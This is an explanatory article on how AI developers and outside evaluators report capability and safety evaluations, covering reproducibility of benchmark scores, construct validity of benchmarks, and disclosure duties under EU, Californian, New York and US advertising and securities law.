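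The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) extended the comparison to eight developers that November, including Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies. It records, for example, which of Anthropic's risk thresholds the tests covered and whether the company tested the version of the model it released. It does not use STREAM's criteria, so it can't show whether the omissions from the spring had become less common.

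Outside evaluators can fill some gaps in disclosure by publishing their own reports. SecureBio, whose assessments follow published principles based on an AI Evaluator Forum standard, has released reports separately from the developers, including one on GPT-5.5. This gives developers less control over which results the public sees.

### Why developers withhold details

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* gives developers' main reasons for withholding evaluation details. Some details could directly help someone build a weapon, which the industry body calls an information hazard. Others could create an attention hazard by alerting people to a way of misusing AI that they hadn't considered.

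The Forum divides information into three tiers. Developers should generally publish their main methods and results, human baselines, the profile of any participants, and the study's limits. They should share complete threat models and detailed methods only with trusted experts and government agencies. They should share specific vulnerabilities, training data and private question sets only with those who need them in order to act.

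The Forum recommends publishing one question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed, so the missing sample questions are hard to defend. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may also fear contamination, but publishing a single question carries little risk. Anthropic could have published one of its 33 questions and stopped using it.

Developers have a better case for withholding elicitation methods. A prompt or tool that brings out a model's full ability in a test may do the same for an attacker, and it may be commercially valuable. The Forum's experts could not agree whether to publish such methods. As a compromise, a developer could publish how many hours its staff spent on elicitation, which would at least show how hard they tried.

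A company that weighs all the evidence together will also find it hard to say in advance which results would change its decision. Reed and colleagues therefore ask only for an indicative list, which the company could revise later. Such a list would have been useful for Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5, which rested on an overall comparison with an earlier model.

Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum want more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to check such a claim, and the details are less likely to help an attacker. The Forum accepts that once a model crosses a threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. The public could therefore learn less about the tests as models become more dangerous, which makes independent confirmation more important.

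### The information behind one score

Outside biology and chemistry, even a simple score can be hard to reproduce. OpenAI's launch table gives GPT-6 Astra 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. To repeat that test, a reader would need most of the following information:

| Information | Why it matters for the 96.0% |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and where it ran | ChatGPT may give slightly different results |
| Reasoning effort | "The maximum at any effort" doesn't identify the setting |
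| Question set and measure | The full GPQA set or a majority vote could give a different score |
| Prompt, worked examples and harness | A model may lose credit if it doesn't follow the answer format |
| Temperature and token limit | These affect how much answers vary and whether long reasoning gets cut off |
| Number of runs and uncertainty | One question is worth half a percentage point in a single run |
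| Who ran the test | The score may be self-reported |
| The answer to each question | A reader needs these for a paired comparison with another model |

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a short summary to accompany a model. It lists the languages and types of input tested, and each benchmark's metric, score and prompting method. It also has room for safety tests and outside risk assessments. They based it on a review of 68 papers about evaluation reporting.

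Their sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, shows how much information is missing. It lists a GPQA Diamond score of 41.7% and the measure, accuracy, but not how many worked examples the prompt contained. Six of the 11 ability scores have no measure listed, and the section for safety tests is empty.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable format for reporting evaluation results. Each run gets a file that records who ran the test, which model and settings they used, and what the score means. A second file can hold the model's answer to each question. If a setting is unknown, the file marks it as missing rather than listing a default.

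The open model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another because the reports used different evaluation harnesses.

Batzner and colleagues have collected results for more than 22,000 models in 31 formats. When they weighted each format equally, the temperature and the token limit each appeared in 23% of records on average, and the service or platform that ran the model appeared in 27%. When they weighted each record equally, the platform was unknown or missing in 98% of records, because some of the largest collections leave it out.

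Recording a test's settings doesn't guarantee that a rerun will give the same result. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests and compared the scores for individual questions with the official records. On one test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, and ordinary randomness could explain the rest. On a reasoning test, the official record for one model contained only empty responses, all scored zero. When the researchers reran the model, it wrote answers, some of them correct. They could find this fault only because they had the individual responses.

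*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and marks what is missing. One view gives researchers the technical settings, and another explains the gaps in plain language for officials. Each score also has a path showing which test, subset and measure it came from, so a result on 500 selected mathematics problems can't be mistaken for one on the full set.

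In a check of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For most tests, the check covered only the temperature and the token limit. For tests of agents, it also covered the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits, and no record contained the plan or the limits.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the collection held scores from both developers and outsiders. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. The developers may have disclosed settings that never reached the database, such as those in PDF footnotes, because the collection relies partly on volunteers and automatic conversion. Some records may also lack a temperature because some reasoning models don't let users set one. But a reader who has to search several documents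 for each setting faces much the same difficulty as if it hadn't been disclosed.

Independent checks are rare too. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score. Of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 showed a gap above Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold. Some of these gaps are probably due to chance, since the threshold was the same for every test and did not allow for each test's sampling error. Epoch AI's comparison of eight models on GPQA Diamond found only small gaps, so agreement may be better on simple tests with fixed answers.

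The gaps also affect research that compares companies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rated ten models on seven measures of ability, safety and openness, and had to estimate 13 of the 70 values. It warns that putting scores on a common scale doesn't make the underlying tests equivalent.

### Do tests measure what they name?

A reader with the complete settings could repeat a test, but the test might still not measure the ability it is named for, which researchers call a problem of construct validity. For example, if a "reasoning" test uses well-known puzzles, a model may pass by remembering them.

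*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from the research literature. The Oxford Internet Institute led the team of 42 researchers from universities and other bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, according to its *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025). The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reports that only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests in their comparisons. The rest did not give readers this check on whether one model's lead over another was more than chance.

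Definitions were another weakness. The Decoder reports that 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but that almost half of those definitions were vague or disputed, leaving only about 40% of all the benchmarks with a clear and accepted definition. Terms such as "reasoning" and "alignment" often lacked one, so two tests of "reasoning" can rank the same models differently without either being wrong.

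In Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests*, Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, says that benchmarks underpin "nearly all claims about advances in AI". The magazine adds that flaws may make scores irrelevant or misleading. A vague definition makes a broad claim unreliable, but a score can still show that one model answers a particular set of questions better than another. The laboratory trial with beginners illustrates the difference between answering biology questions and helping someone do laboratory work.

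The review used GPT-4o mini to screen papers, which may have wrongly excluded some, and few people reviewed each paper. It also left out industry benchmarks that had not been formally peer-reviewed, so its percentages don't describe companies' private tests, such as OpenAI's internal programming benchmark.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate the models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can fine companies for breaches from 2 August 2026.

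Dhar and colleagues want public reports to include the evidence from these tests, but Article 55 doesn't require companies to publish it. Companies must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, for the Commission's AI Office. The word "standardised" is also difficult to apply in practice. Batzner and colleagues argue that current tools and reports lack even the basic standardisation needed for reproducible risk assessments.

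The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. They must make a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators. The report should include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office should therefore see the kind of examples that Reed and colleagues could not find in any of the public reports. The public may get only a summary, from which a company can remove sensitive information.

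California's SB 53 requires developers to publish more. Its strictest duties, in force since 1 January 2026, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require the details listed in STREAM, such as the number of questions or the make-up of an expert baseline, so a short summary could probably satisfy it.

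SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. They must describe the kind of information they redacted, justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The prohibition could apply to a misleading score in a safety assessment, but usually not to an inflated score in a sales table.

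New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Official guidance can recommend more detailed disclosure than these laws require. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, voluntary guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test and document its data, measures and methods.

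### Advertising and securities law

Older laws against deceptive advertising cover sales claims, and American authorities have used them against companies that published accuracy figures for AI products. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a proposed order against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing on general text had found an accuracy of only 53%. The order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any such claim.

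In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarises hospital records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, and the state alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them. If developers had a similar duty for the benchmark tables they release with new models, they would have to publish much of the information behind each score.

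In both cases, the authorities considered a company's own accuracy figures false or unsupported. Neither case concerned a public benchmark such as GPQA Diamond. A genuine launch score can still mislead, for instance when two models in the same row of a table used different harnesses. A regulator would then have to show that the comparison misled customers about something that mattered to them, which is harder when a footnote discloses part of the difference.

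Securities law protects investors rather than customers. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Those claims did not concern how well a model performed on a test. An investor challenging a claim about a benchmark score would generally have to show that it was misleading and important enough to affect a decision to buy or sell shares.
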